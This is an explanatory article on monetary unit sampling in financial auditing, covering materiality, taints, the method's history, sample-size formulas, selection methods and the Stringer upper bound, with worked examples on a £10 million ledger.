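# Monetary unit sampling in financial auditing, and its use for reviewing decisions by consequence

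## What an auditor's sample has to show

Monetary unit sampling (MUS) is a way for financial auditors to choose which entries in a set of accounts to check. The auditor treats every pound or dollar of recorded value as a separate unit, draws some of those units at random, and examines the entries they belong to. An entry of £10,000 has about a hundred times the chance of selection that an entry of £100 has. From the errors in the sample, the auditor works out an upper limit on the total overstatement in the accounts. The method dates from around 1960, and many writers call it dollar-unit sampling. Statisticians class it under probability proportional to size (PPS) sampling, which covers any design where an item's chance of selection is proportional to a known measure of its size. The same idea is worth considering wherever an organisation makes more decisions than it can review and some mistakes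 do far more harm than others, as with many automated decisions.

### The auditor's opinion

An external auditor is an accountant, independent of the company, who gives an opinion on the financial statements its managers have prepared. Under IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 200* (2026), the Irish audit regulator's version of an international standard, that opinion concerns only material misstatement. A misstatement is a gap, caused by error or fraud, between what the statements report and what the accounting rules require. It is material if, alone or together with others, it could reasonably be expected to influence the economic decisions of people who rely on the statements. The auditor is not responsible for finding smaller misstatements.

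The auditor also does not promise certainty. For companies listed in the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules, and its *AS 1000* requires "reasonable assurance", which is a high but not absolute level of assurance.

Checking every entry would usually cost too much and take too long. *AS 2315*, the PCAOB's standard on audit sampling, allows an auditor to accept some uncertainty when the cost and time of examining everything outweigh the harm that a wrong conclusion from a sample could do. Otherwise the auditor has to examine everything, though this is seldom necessary. IAASA adds that financial information loses value as it ages, so users expect an opinion within a reasonable time. It also warns that cost alone never justifies omitting a procedure that has no substitute.

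Even a complete check would leave some doubt, because managers may withhold records and colluding staff may forge them. Auditors have neither the power to search premises nor the training to authenticate documents. Sampling adds another source of doubt, the only one of these that an auditor can measure.

### Book values, audited values and taints

The population is the full set of entries the auditor wants to draw a conclusion about. Suppose it is a ledger of 1,000 unpaid customer invoices totalling £1 million, the amount shown on the balance sheet as owed by customers.

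The auditor compares two values for each invoice examined. The book value is the amount in the ledger, say £100. The audited value is the amount the auditor finds to be correct after checking the order, the delivery note and any payments, say £75. This invoice has an overstatement of £25. If the customer really owed £110, it would have an understatement of £10.

The taint of an item is its misstatement divided by its book value. The invoice recorded at £100 that should be £75 has a taint of 0.25, meaning that 25p of every recorded pound is overstated. *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing*, a 1988 report by the US National Research Council, describes a common case in which the taint is 1.00, where the customer has paid in full but nobody has recorded the payment.

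Tolerable misstatement is the largest total misstatement the auditor can accept in the population. In a PCAOB illustration, it is $50,000 for a $1 million account. The auditor considers the other accounts when setting it, because errors that are immaterial in each account may add up to a material misstatement.

A confidence level describes how often a procedure gives a true answer. When an auditor reports, at 95% confidence, that total overstatement is no more than £40,000, the method used should set a limit at or above the true figure in at least 95 of every 100 samples. This particular limit of £40,000 is either high enough or too low, and the auditor does not know which.

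### How many errors, and how much money

Auditors use samples for two purposes. Sometimes they want to know how often staff break a procedure, for instance how many payments went out without a second signature. Every payment counts equally toward that rate, and a payment missing that signature may still be for the right amount. At other times they want to know whether a recorded total is wrong by more than they can tolerate, and then a count of errors can be badly misleading.

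Compare two ledgers, each with 1,000 invoices and a total of £1 million. In one, fifty invoices are too high by £10 each. In the other, 999 invoices are perfect and the last, recorded at £60,000, is for goods that never left the warehouse. The first ledger has an error rate of 5% and a total overstatement of £500. The second has an error rate of 0.1% and an overstatement of £60,000, more than a tolerable misstatement of £50,000. Fifty invoices drawn at random would include the false one only 5 times in 100. Fifty pounds drawn at random would land in it at least once about 95 times in 100. (In practice an auditor would pull out an invoice that large and check it regardless.)

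The National Academies Press report describes a five-item population in which counting the errors by item gives quite a different result from counting them by dollar. The audited values below follow from its figures.

| Item | Book value | Audited value | Overstatement | Taint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $300 | $270 | $30 | 0.10 |
| 2 | $800 | $760 | $40 | 0.05 |
| 3 | $600 | $540 | $60 | 0.10 |
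| 4 | $200 | $150 | $50 | 0.25 |
| 5 | $100 | $0 | $100 | 1.00 |
| Total | $2,000 | $1,720 | $280 | |

All five items are wrong, so the error rate by count is 100%, a number that gives no hint of whether the total is out by $5 or by $2,000. The taints are more informative, but their distribution depends on what the auditor counts:

| Taint | Share of items | Share of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20% | 40% |
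| 0.10 | 40% | 45% |
| 0.25 | 20% | 10% |
| 1.00 | 20% | 5% |

One of the five items is wholly false, but it accounts for only one dollar in twenty. The average taint is 0.30 over the five items and 0.14 over the 2,000 dollars. Multiplying each average by the total book value gives $600 and $280, and only the second is the true overstatement. An average over dollars weights each taint by the item's book value. Since taint times book value is the item's misstatement, the weighted average equals total misstatement divided by total book value. An auditor who draws dollars at random and records the taint of the item behind each one is therefore estimating this ratio directly.

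Selecting by recorded value can make the largest overstatement less likely to be found than selecting items at random. In this small population, item 5 has the largest overstatement but the smallest chance of selection. A dollar drawn at random falls in it one time in twenty, whereas an item drawn at random would be item 5 one time in five. Selection by recorded value favors the items that *could* contain the most overstatement, because an amount owed to the company can rarely be overstated by more than its book value, but those items don't necessarily contain the most.

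In real ledgers, larger items are more likely to contain errors. Johnson, Leitch and Neter, whose work the National Academies Press report summarises, studied 55 audits of money owed by customers and 26 of inventory. In the median customer ledger, items with errors made up 2.4% of all items and 4.0% of the dollars. For inventory, the figures were 15.4% and 18.6%. The accounting firm had picked these data sets because they contained many errors, so ordinary ledgers probably contain fewer.

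### Wrong conclusions from a sample

A random sample can lead an auditor to wrongly accept or wrongly reject a ledger. If the £1 million ledger is overstated by £80,000 but the sample happens to miss most of the bad invoices, the auditor may conclude that the overstatement is within the tolerable £50,000, an error called incorrect acceptance. Incorrect rejection can occur if the ledger is overstated by only £10,000 but the sample happens to include an unusual number of bad invoices, so the auditor concludes that the ledger is materially wrong.

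The confidence level limits the risk of incorrect acceptance. Suppose an auditor accepts a ledger only when a 95% upper limit on its overstatement is at or below the tolerable amount. A ledger overstated by more than that is accepted only if the limit falls below the true overstatement, which happens in at most 5% of samples when the method is valid. The risk of incorrect rejection has no such cap, but the auditor can reduce it by taking a larger sample.

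Auditors tolerate this imbalance because a wrongful rejection prompts further review, while a wrongful acceptance gives nobody a reason to look again. After a rejection, managers dispute the finding and the auditor does more work, which the PCAOB expects will ordinarily lead to the correct conclusion. The audit costs more than it should have, but the opinion is sound. After a wrongful acceptance, the error goes into the published accounts under a clean opinion. IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 530* (2022) also distinguishes mistakes that reduce an audit's effectiveness from those that reduce its efficiency. IAASA even excludes wrongful reports of material misstatement from its definition of audit risk because it considers them ordinarily insignificant.

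This ranking comes from the auditor's position, not from the statistics. When the US tax authority samples a company's expense claims, it worries about disallowing expenses that the law permits and so overcharging tax. The National Academies Press report explains that the authority therefore wants a cautious limit on the opposite side from the auditor's. Anyone who borrows the auditor's method should first ask which mistake will go uncorrected.

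Both mistakes are examples of sampling risk, the chance that an auditor reaches a different conclusion from a sample than they would by applying the same check to every entry. Calculating that chance requires a random sample and probability theory. The FRC, the British regulator, uses the term "statistical sampling" only for work that uses both.

Nonsampling risk is the risk of reaching a wrong conclusion for any reason other than sampling, so it would remain even if the auditor checked the entire ledger. The auditor may choose a test that cannot reveal the error. For example, writing to the customers on a list will never uncover a customer whom the list omits. The auditor may also examine a faulty document and fail to notice the fault. The PCAOB holds that planning and supervision can make this risk negligible, while IAASA holds that some risk of missing a misstatement always remains. The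 upper limit calculated from a sample does not account for this risk, so the stated 95% confidence holds only if the auditor is right about every item examined.

### Where the method came from

Lewis Carman's "The Efficacy of Tests", published in *The American Accountant* in 1933, was the first attempt to calculate an auditor's sampling risk. Carman applied a simple probability model, according to National Academies Press' *Bibliography of Statistical Practice in Auditing*, an annotated list in the 1988 report. Van Heerden's Dutch work *Steekproeven als middel van accountantscontrole* ("Sampling as a means of auditing", 1961) contains the earliest known proposal to sample money instead of entries.

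Kriens (1962), in *De methoden van De Wolff en Van Heerden*, set out the procedure. Take a list of payments, such as the claims an insurer paid in a year, where the danger is that someone has entered more than the claim documents support. Number every guilder on the list in order. Draw *n* of the numbers at random, find the entries they fall in, and look for the supporting documents. Accept the list only if the documents cover every guilder drawn; after one serious error, check every entry. If a fraction φ of the guilders has no support, the chance of accepting the list anyway is

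(1 − φ)ⁿ

because each of the *n* draws must miss the bad guilders. The sample size in most common use was 459. With 1% of the money unsupported, the chance of wrongly accepting the list is then 0.99%. With only 0.1% unsupported, the list passes 63% of the time, and in the other 37% the auditor does a full check that an auditor who could tolerate 1% did not need. The calculation also gives a feel for nonsampling risk. If the checker overlooks one unsupported guilder in five, the 0.99% rises to about 2.5%, and nothing in the sample reveals the change.

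Van Heerden treated each guilder as either right or wrong. For an entry of 100 guilders that should have been 80, he counted the first 80 as right and the last 20 as wrong. An auditor who works with taints would assign a taint of 0.20 to each of the 100 guilders. Both methods give an average error of 0.20 per guilder.

Van Heerden's work was slow to reach American accountants, who by then had their own sampling plan. In the autumn of 1958 Kenneth Stringer, a partner at the accounting firm Haskins & Sells, began studying whether the firm could use statistical sampling. His colleague Stoker (1971) recalled in *Using statistics in auditing* that Stringer found existing techniques did not meet all of an auditor's objectives, and that the firm hired Frederick Stephan, a sampling specialist at Princeton University, to work with him on the problem. Lawyers, a second statistician and a committee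 of five partners with no special mathematical training reviewed the resulting plan during two years of field tests. The firm adopted it in 1962, according to Tucker (1994), and Stringer presented it to the American Statistical Association in 1963.

Stoker was promoting his own firm's product, but he had telling evidence that auditors needed one. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants had given eight accountants from different firms the same facts about an imaginary company and asked how much each would test. For counting inventory, their answers ranged from 5% of its value to 60%. Stoker also reported that accountants commonly objected to random samples because they wanted to look at the large transactions, and a random draw of entries produced mostly small ones. Drawing dollars at random, instead of entries, met that objection.

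The requirement that most shaped the plan was that, for an auditor, "all samples which include no errors should result in identical evaluations", as Stringer put it. Such samples are common, since a ledger with an error rate of 2% will often yield a sample with one error or none. Stringer was objecting to a standard survey method, which would estimate the correct total by multiplying the average audited value in the sample by the number of items. In the ledger of 1,000 invoices and £1 million, one error-free sample might average £980 and give an estimate of £980,000, which looks like a £20,000 overstatement. Another might average £1,030 and suggest that the ledger is £30,000 too low, even though the auditor has found no error in either sample.

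When a sample contains no errors, estimating from the errors alone is useless, because the usual formula always returns an overstatement of zero with a margin of uncertainty of zero. Monetary unit sampling gives a usable upper limit on the overstatement instead. Every taint in an error-free sample is zero, so the limit depends only on the sample size, the total book value and the confidence level, not on which invoices were drawn. By Van Heerden's calculation, any error-free sample of 459 guilders lets an auditor state with 99% confidence that no more than about 1% of the recorded money lacks support.

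## Drawing the sample and setting its size

Kriens described a procedure in which the auditor drew each guilder with its own random number. Auditors now more often take evenly spaced units from a single random starting point, which is quicker and never misses a very large item. Suppose a company's ledger of unpaid customer invoices has a book value of £10 million, the tolerable misstatement is £500,000, and the auditor wants to draw 80 individual pounds.

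### Selecting pounds at a fixed interval

The auditor works through six steps:

1. List every invoice, and check that the list adds up to the £10 million in the accounts. Set aside zero and negative entries, which need a separate test.
2. Write beside each invoice the running total of book value so far.
3. Divide the total by the sample size to get the sampling interval: £10 million / 80 = £125,000.
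4. Pick a random whole number from 1 to 125,000. Here it is 47,000.
5. Mark the 47,000th pound, then the 172,000th, the 297,000th and so on, one interval apart, to the end of the list.
6. Find the invoice that contains each marked pound, and examine the whole invoice.

The start of the list might look like this:

| Invoice | Book value | Running total | Pounds marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £25,000 | £25,000 | none |
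| B | £500 | £25,500 | none |
| C | £60,000 | £85,500 | 47,000th |
| D | £9,500 | £95,000 | none |
| E | £300,000 | £395,000 | 172,000th and 297,000th |
| F | £40,000 | £435,000 | 422,000th |

AICPA's *Audit sampling* (1983), a guide from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, compares each selected dollar to a hook that pulls out the entire invoice. When the 47,000th pound is selected, the auditor therefore records the taint of invoice C as a whole. If the paperwork for invoice C is missing and no other check is adequate, the auditor may not replace it with an easier invoice. GAO's *Financial Audit Manual* (2026), the US Government Accountability Office's manual for audits of federal bodies, requires auditors to treat such an item as misstated.

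The auditor can make the same selection on an adding machine by entering the random start as a negative number and adding the invoices one at a time. Whenever an invoice brings the subtotal to zero or above, the auditor selects that invoice and subtracts the interval until the subtotal is negative again. At the end, the subtotal plus the random start plus all the subtracted intervals should equal the ledger total, so the procedure also checks the company's addition.

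An invoice's chance of selection follows from the spacing. The marks are £125,000 apart, and an invoice of £25,000 covers 25,000 consecutive pounds, so 25,000 of the 125,000 possible starting points put a mark inside it. In general, for a sample of *n* units,

chance of selection = min(1, *n* × book value of the item / total book value)

The £25,000 invoice has a 20% chance of being selected and the £500 invoice a 0.4% chance. Small invoices are still sampled as a group. If the ledger contains 4,000 invoices of £500, they total £2 million, and 16 of the 80 marks fall among them.

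### Items larger than the interval

Invoice E is larger than the interval between marks, so at least one mark falls in it whatever the starting point. Items at least as large as the interval are called certainty items because they are always selected. At £300,000, invoice E is 2.4 intervals long, so it contains two marks for 60% of starting points and three for the other 40%.

An invoice may contain more than one of the monetary units drawn, but the auditor examines it only once, so the number of invoices examined can be smaller than the number of units drawn. In an AICPA case study, an auditor named Andrews plans a sample of 289 from a bank's commercial loans and ends up with 281 customer balances. Certainty items, which are larger than the sampling interval and so are always selected, can also hold much of the money. The European Commission's *Guidance on sampling methods for audit authorities*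 (2013), written for the auditors of EU regional spending, works through a programme of 3,852 projects costing €4.2 billion. With 136 planned selections, 24 projects exceed the interval and account for about a third of the spending. The auditor examines all 24, so their errors count at the actual amount, with no allowance for sampling.

The AICPA keeps the interval unchanged and accepts the smaller number of items. The European Commission's main procedure removes the certainty items first, then divides the remaining money by the number of remaining selections to get a new interval. A few more items may exceed this new interval. EEA Grants' *Sampling Guidance* (2021) tells auditors of projects funded by Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein to repeat the calculation until no remaining item is larger than the interval.

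Suppose the £10 million ledger had three invoices above £125,000, totalling £650,000. Removing them would leave £9.35 million for 77 selections, giving an interval of £121,429. An invoice of £123,000, which was below the original interval, would now be a certainty item too. Removing it would reduce the interval to £121,408, and if no other invoice exceeded that, the auditor could start selecting. The smaller invoices would then be slightly more likely to be selected. The rest of the running example keeps the simpler interval of £125,000.

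### How many units to draw

The usual calculation starts from a sample in which the auditor finds no errors. By Kriens's formula, if a fraction *p* of the recorded money is false, *n* independent pounds all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is small, this is very close to a simpler expression:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*np*)

The auditor wants this chance to be no more than 5% when the false money reaches the tolerable amount. Since e^(−3.0) is about 0.05, *np* has to be 3.0. At that point *p* equals the tolerable misstatement divided by the total book value, so

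*n* = 3.0 × total book value / tolerable misstatement

For the £10 million ledger, this is 3.0 × £10 million / £500,000, or 60 units. The exact expression gives 59. The approximation always gives a slightly larger sample. At 99% confidence and 1% false money, it gives 461 units, compared with the 459 that Dutch auditors used.

Auditors call the 3.0 a reliability factor. It depends only on how much risk of wrongly accepting the ledger the auditor will tolerate. AICPA lists factors of 1, 2 and 3 for risks of about 37%, 14% and 5%, which are e^(−1), e^(−2) and e^(−3). For this ledger, those factors give samples of 20, 40 and 60 units. GAO's manual uses the same three levels, expressed as 63%, 86% and 95% assurance. An auditor might tolerate a 37% risk from the sample when other evidence already suggests that the ledger is sound.

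The interval is the tolerable misstatement divided by the reliability factor, so it does not depend on the number of invoices or the size of the ledger. If the ledger doubles to £20 million and the tolerable misstatement stays at £500,000, the interval stays the same and the sample doubles. The auditor can therefore begin selecting before the year's records are complete, which the AICPA considers one of the method's advantages.

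The derivation assumes that each misstated pound is wholly false, which is the hardest case to detect. An overstatement of £500,000 might consist of £500,000 of invented invoices, which make up 5% of the ledger, or of £1 million of real invoices recorded at twice their proper value, which make up 10%. A random sample of 60 pounds would miss all the invented invoices 4.6% of the time and all the doubled ones 0.2% of the time.

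### Leaving room for errors

A sample of 60 is large enough only if it contains no errors. The upper limit is then exactly £500,000, the most the auditor can tolerate, so even a small overstatement would push it too high. With 80 units, the error-free limit is 3.0 × £125,000, or £375,000, which leaves £125,000 of room, enough for an error or two of modest taint.

AICPA plans for this by reducing the tolerable misstatement before calculating the size. The auditor estimates how much misstatement the ledger probably contains, multiplies it by an expansion factor, and subtracts the result:

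*n* = reliability factor × total book value / (tolerable misstatement − expansion factor × expected misstatement)

The expansion factor, which is 1.6 at 95% confidence, is above 1 because errors in a sample increase both the uncertainty and the estimate. AICPA gives the example of a $500,000 account with a tolerable misstatement of $15,000. An auditor who expects no errors needs to sample 100 units, and one who expects $3,000 of error needs 147. By the same formula, 80 units suit the £10 million ledger if the auditor expects about £78,000 of misstatement, or 0.8% of the total.

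The table gives the sizes for that ledger at other settings, using the European Commission's expansion factors of 1.6, 1.5 and 1.3.

| Confidence | No misstatement expected | £100,000 expected | £200,000 expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 89 | 167 |
| 90% | 47 | 66 | 116 |
| 80% | 33 | 44 | 68 |

Lowering the confidence from 95% to 80% roughly halves the sample. Expected misstatement matters at least as much, and each increase adds more units than the last. At 95% confidence, the first £100,000 of expected misstatement adds 29 units and the second adds 78. At £312,500 the denominator is zero, so the formula gives no sample size. The AICPA warns that the method overstates the sample size as expected misstatement approaches the tolerable amount.

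It also offers printed tables as a more exact alternative, but the sample sizes in them rise in steps. In the $500,000 account, an expected error of $2,500 needs 157 units. An expected error of $3,000 falls between two columns, so the auditor uses the higher one and needs 208 units, compared with 147 under the formula. A sample of about 157 units can contain one wholly false item and still pass, and a sample of about 208 can contain two.

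The estimate of expected misstatement is a judgement and is easy to get wrong. The European Commission advises auditors to start from last year's result and adjust it for any change in the organisation's controls. If there is no earlier result, they can examine a small pilot sample. If a pilot is impractical, they can assume a misstatement of 10% to 30% of the tolerable amount. A pilot is slow in monetary unit sampling because it consists largely of big items, which take the longest to check.

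An auditor can also plan for more error than they expect. Andrews, in the AICPA case study, thinks the bank's $5 million of loans contain little error, if any. But he has little time to finish and would struggle to extend the sample if he found errors, so he allows for $10,000 of error, against a tolerable $55,000. This raises the sample from 210 to 289 at 90% confidence and makes it less likely that he will have to extend it later.

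Some auditors use a formula that also accounts for how much the taints vary. The European Commission applies it to its €4.2 billion programme, with a tolerable error of 2%, an expected error of 0.4% and 90% confidence, and gets 77 selections. The reliability-factor formula gives 165 for the same inputs, and the Commission calls it "conservative" because it ignores the variation. The smaller sample is large enough if last year's sample is a good guide to how much this year's taints will vary. It's a poor guide when errors are rare, because one or two invoices then determine the whole estimate of the variation.

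### Other ways of choosing the pounds

The sample-size formula assumes independent draws, but pounds selected at even intervals are not independent. This makes little practical difference if the list has been shuffled, but the sample can be badly unrepresentative if the list is ordered.

The £10 million ledger might belong to a franchise company and list what 80 branches owe, one branch after another. Suppose each branch has the same charges in the same order, totalling £125,000 and including a false management fee of £6,250, so that the false fees add up to £500,000. With an interval of £125,000, the marks fall at the same place in every branch's list. Each false fee still has its proper 5% chance of selection, but the auditor selects either all 80 or none, and 95% of starting points select none. If the auditor instead drew 80 pounds independently, the sample would miss every false fee less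 than 2% of the time.

Few real ledgers are so regular, though rents, payrolls and subscriptions can come close. The simplest remedy is to shuffle the list before adding it up, as the European Commission recommends. Auditors should check that their software does this. In jfa, a free audit package for the R programming language, fixed-interval selection takes the first unit of each interval and leaves the list in its original order unless the user changes the settings, according to the manual *Selecting statistical audit samples*. If an auditor accepts both defaults, nothing about the selection is random, and anyone with the list and the sample size could predict which invoices the auditor will check.

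A list ordered by region or month can also help, because evenly spaced selection points cover every region or month in proportion to its money, whereas independent draws might cluster in a few of them. But the auditor has to know that the order contains no cycle that matches the sampling interval.

Random selection draws each of the 80 pounds independently, as Kriens did. Patterns in the list cannot distort the sample, and the auditor can enlarge it simply by drawing more pounds. (A fixed-interval sample is harder to enlarge. AICPA suggests halving the interval and keeping the same starting point, which doubles the sample and retains every item already examined.) But independent draws can cluster and miss large items. An invoice of £125,000, which fixed-interval selection always catches, has only a 63% chance of appearing among 80 independent draws. An auditor who prefers random selection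 should first set aside the large invoices and examine them all.

Cell selection is a compromise in which the auditor divides the ledger into 80 cells of £125,000 and draws one random pound from each. The selected pounds are no longer evenly spaced, so a cycle in the list does no harm. In the franchise ledger, all 80 draws would miss the fee less than 2% of the time. But an invoice is certain to be in the sample only if it is at least twice the interval, because a smaller one might not fill a whole cell. An invoice of £125,000 that lies half in one cell and half in the next has a 25% chance of being missed and a 25% chance of being selected twice. If an item smaller than the interval is selected twice and contains an error, GAO has the auditor list it twice, because each selection represents a separate £125,000 of the ledger.

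Sieve selection doesn't need the running total. The auditor gives each invoice its own random number between 0 and £125,000, and examines the invoice if its book value is larger than the number. A £25,000 invoice has a 20% chance of being selected, and anything above £125,000 is always selected. No invoice can be selected twice, and the order of the list doesn't matter. However, the sample size varies, and in a ledger of small invoices, an auditor who planned for 80 could easily end up with 70 or 90.

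Hoogduin, Hall and Tsay removed that inconvenience in 2010 with a modified sieve, which jfa includes. The auditor draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each invoice, divides the book value by it, and takes the 80 invoices with the largest results. A £25,000 invoice with a random number of 0.10 gives £250,000, and a £100,000 invoice with 0.90 gives about £111,000, so the smaller invoice ranks higher in this case.

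In the thesis *Monetary-unit sampling*, Horgan (1994) compared these families of methods and tried out new ones. The methods gave upper limits that were about equally reliable and tight, but they differed in precision. Fixed-interval and cell selection did well in ledgers with large items, and sieve selection did well where items were large and errors rare. On this evidence, an auditor has more to gain from shuffling the list and handling large items properly than from deliberating over which method to use.

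### Selecting by value or sorting into bands

Long before monetary unit sampling, auditors concentrated on large items by sorting the ledger into bands by value, called strata, and checking a larger share of the items in the higher bands. In another AICPA case study, an auditor named Jones has 1,100 customer balances totalling $4.25 million. He examines all five balances above $50,000. He then divides a sample of 110 between the other two bands roughly in proportion to the money in each, taking 73 of the 250 balances between $3,000 and $50,000 and 37 of the 845 below $3,000.

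Every balance within a band has the same chance of selection, and that chance jumps at the boundary between bands. The comparison below shows Jones's bands alongside a monetary unit sample of 110 from the same $3.75 million, with a sampling interval of about $34,100.

| Balance | Chance in Jones's bands | Chance in a monetary unit sample |
|---|---|---|
| $300 | 4.4% | 0.9% |
| $2,990 | 4.4% | 8.8% |
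| $3,000 | 29.2% | 8.8% |
| $20,000 | 29.2% | 58.7% |
| $49,000 | 29.2% | 100% |

In Jones's sample, an extra ten dollars of book value that moves a balance into the next band makes it nearly seven times as likely to be selected. More bands would make these steps smaller, and with very many narrow bands the selection probabilities would approach those of monetary unit sampling. This is why AICPA describes PPS selection as stratifying automatically, and why the European Commission sees no point in adding value bands to it. The Commission does recommend separate samples for regions, programmes or risk classes if their error levels probably differ, since book value doesn't reflect those differences.

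According to EEA Grants, selection by value needs fewer items than an equal-chance sample when book values vary widely and larger items tend to contain larger errors. The European Commission considers the second condition common in audits, but the evidence is more mixed. National Academies Press reports that in the ledgers Johnson, Leitch and Neter studied, larger items were wrong more often, but the average size of an error showed no clear link to book value. The spread of errors did tend to grow with book value, which favours checking large items more closely because they are the most likely to contain an unusually big error.

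Bands are better suited to ledgers with frequent errors. An auditor who uses them usually estimates the total from the average and spread of the differences in each band, using methods called classical variables sampling. AICPA finds that a monetary unit sample is usually smaller than a classical one when the auditor expects no errors. As expected errors increase, the monetary unit sample grows, as it did for the £10 million ledger, and the classical sample can become the smaller of the two. GAO's auditors use monetary unit sampling when they expect at most 10% of the sampling units to contain misstatements, and classical variables sampling when they expect more than 30%. In between, they consult a sampling specialist. GAO also prefers the classical method when an item could be wrong by more than its book value, as can happen with understatements.

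## Calculating the upper limit on misstatement

After examining the 80 invoices sampled from the £10 million ledger, the auditor has a taint for each one, usually zero. From these taints they calculate a projected misstatement, which is the best single estimate of the total misstatement, and an upper misstatement limit, which adds an allowance for sampling error. GAO auditors use the projected misstatement when they ask managers to correct the accounts, and the upper limit when they judge how much error could still be in them.

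### Projecting the errors found

Each selected pound stands for one sampling interval, here £125,000. If invoice C is recorded at £60,000 but should be £45,000, its taint is 0.25 and the auditor projects an error of 0.25 × £125,000, or £31,250. A £500 invoice that should be £375 also has a taint of 0.25, so it gives the same projection, although its error is only £125. The small invoice had a 0.4% chance of selection, so it represents about 250 invoices like itself, and 250 errors of £125 make £31,250. Invoice C represents only about two invoices like itself because it had a 48% chance of selection.

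Adding up the projections is the same as multiplying the average taint in the sample by the total book value. This estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over all possible samples equals the true total. To see why, suppose invoice *i* has book value *y*ᵢ and overstatement *d*ᵢ, and the ledger has total book value *Y* and total overstatement *D*. A random pound falls in invoice *i* with probability *y*ᵢ / *Y* and then gives a taint of *d*ᵢ / *y*ᵢ. The expected taint is therefore

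Σ (*y*ᵢ / *Y*) × (*d*ᵢ / *y*ᵢ) = Σ *d*ᵢ / *Y* = *D* / *Y*

The book values cancel, and multiplying by *Y* leaves *D*. This holds whenever every pound has the same chance of selection, even if the pounds are selected at a fixed interval and so are not independent.

An unbiased estimate can still be far from the truth in any one sample. The five-item population in the National Academies Press report has a book value of $2,000 and a true overstatement of $280. If an auditor samples a single dollar, the projected overstatement is $100 with a probability of 40%, $200 with 45%, $500 with 10% and $2,000 with 5%. The probability-weighted average is $280, but the projection is too low 85% of the time. Much the same happens in ledgers with a few wholly false invoices, because most samples miss those invoices.

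The usual survey method would add a margin to the estimated misstatement based on how much the sampled taints vary. With one taint of 0.25 among 80, it gives a 95% upper limit of about £82,700. That limit is too low, because even a ledger with £375,000 of invented invoices would yield an error-free sample of 80 pounds about 5% of the time. Neter and Loebbecke tested such limits on real audit data and found that they often failed to reach their stated confidence, according to a summary in the National Academies Press report.

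### Building the limit from a count of errors

Stringer's solution, now called the Stringer bound, starts from a simpler problem in which every pound is either correct or wholly false. The auditor counts the false pounds in the sample, then calculates how many such samples would have to contain on average for a count this low or lower to occur only 5% of the time. The calculation uses the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, independent events. If the average is *F*, the chance of finding no false pounds is e^(−*F*). Setting this to 0.05 gives an *F* of 3.00, the same factor used to set the sample size. The chance of finding one or none is e^(−*F*)(1 + *F*), and setting this to 0.05 gives 4.75.

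The table shows the AICPA's factors for the first few errors and the upper limits they would give for the £10 million ledger if every error were a wholly false pound.

| False pounds in the sample | 95% factor | Increase | Limit with 80 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | | £375,000 |
| 1 | 4.75 | 1.75 | £593,750 |
| 2 | 6.30 | 1.55 | £787,500 |
| 3 | 7.76 | 1.46 | £970,000 |
| 4 | 9.16 | 1.40 | £1,145,000 |
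| 5 | 10.52 | 1.36 | £1,315,000 |

Most misstated invoices are only partly wrong, so treating each of them as wholly false would make the limit too high. The Stringer bound adds only part of each increase. A taint of 0.25 adds a quarter of it, and a taint of 1.00 adds all of it. The auditor ranks the taints from largest to smallest, *t*₁, *t*₂ and so on down to *t*ₘ, and calculates

upper limit = *I* × [*F*₀ + (*F*₁ − *F*₀)*t*₁ + (*F*₂ − *F*₁)*t*₂ + … + (*F*ₘ − *F*ₘ₋₁)*t*ₘ]

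where *I* is the sampling interval and *F*₀, *F*₁, *F*₂ are the factors for zero, one and two errors. At 95% confidence this becomes

upper limit = *I* × [3.00 + 1.75*t*₁ + 1.55*t*₂ + 1.46*t*₃ + …]

The term 3.00 × *I* is the basic allowance, which the AICPA calls basic precision. It remains even when the auditor finds no errors, because an error-free sample doesn't prove that the ledger is error-free. Each of the other terms is larger than the projection it comes from. For example, of the 1.75 that multiplies the largest taint, 1.00 accounts for the projection and 0.75 is a further allowance for sampling error.

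The factors can also come from the binomial distribution, which is exact for a fixed number of independent draws. For an error-free sample of 80, the binomial gives a limit of about £367,500 instead of £375,000. According to the National Academies Press report, practitioners widely use the Poisson version, which is slightly more cautious and uses the same short table for every sample size.

The formula may look arbitrary, but there is a way to make sense of it. Divide every pound in the ledger into 100 pennies, and if an invoice has a taint of 0.25, count the first 25 pennies of each of its pounds as false and the other 75 as correct. Now suppose that the 80 sampled pounds include one with a taint of 1.00 and one with a taint of 0.25. At each of the first 25 penny positions, two of the 80 pennies are false, so the factor is 6.30. At each of the other 75 positions, only one is false, so the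 factor is 4.75. The average over all 100 positions is

0.25 × 6.30 + 0.75 × 4.75 = 5.1375

and the formula gives the same figure, since 3.00 + 1.75 × 1.00 + 1.55 × 0.25 is also 5.1375. The Stringer bound is thus an average of 100 simpler limits, one for each penny position.

This doesn't prove that the bound is valid. Each of the 100 limits is high enough in at least 95% of samples, but they can be too low in different samples, so their average isn't guaranteed to be high enough in 95% of samples. When the National Academies Press report appeared in 1988, the bound had been reliable in simulations, but nobody had proved that it was valid in general. Abraham (2026), in *Exact, narrow and fast*, recommends a different limit, proposed by the statistician Norbert Gaffke, for which such a proof now exists.

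### Evaluating the £10 million ledger

The tolerable misstatement for the ledger is £500,000. These are the results for several possible samples:

| Units drawn | Taints found | Projected misstatement | Upper limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | none | £0 | £375,000 | passes |
| 80 | 0.25 | £31,250 | £429,700 | passes |
| 80 | 1.00, 0.25 | £156,250 | £642,200 | fails |
| 60 | none | £0 | £500,000 | just passes |
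| 60 | 0.25 | £41,700 | £572,900 | fails |

With the single taint of 0.25, the limit is £375,000 plus 1.75 × £31,250. If the auditor also finds a wholly false invoice, its taint of 1.00 ranks first and adds 1.75 × £125,000, or £218,750. The taint of 0.25 then ranks second and adds 1.55 × £31,250, or about £48,400.

With a sample of 60 and an interval of £166,667, any error in the sample pushes the upper limit above the tolerable misstatement. With a sample of 80, the limit stays within the tolerable amount if the sample contains one taint of up to 0.57, two of up to 0.30 each or three of up to 0.21 each. A single wholly false invoice would push the limit above that amount, however small the invoice. For example, a false £500 invoice would raise the limit from £375,000 to £593,750.

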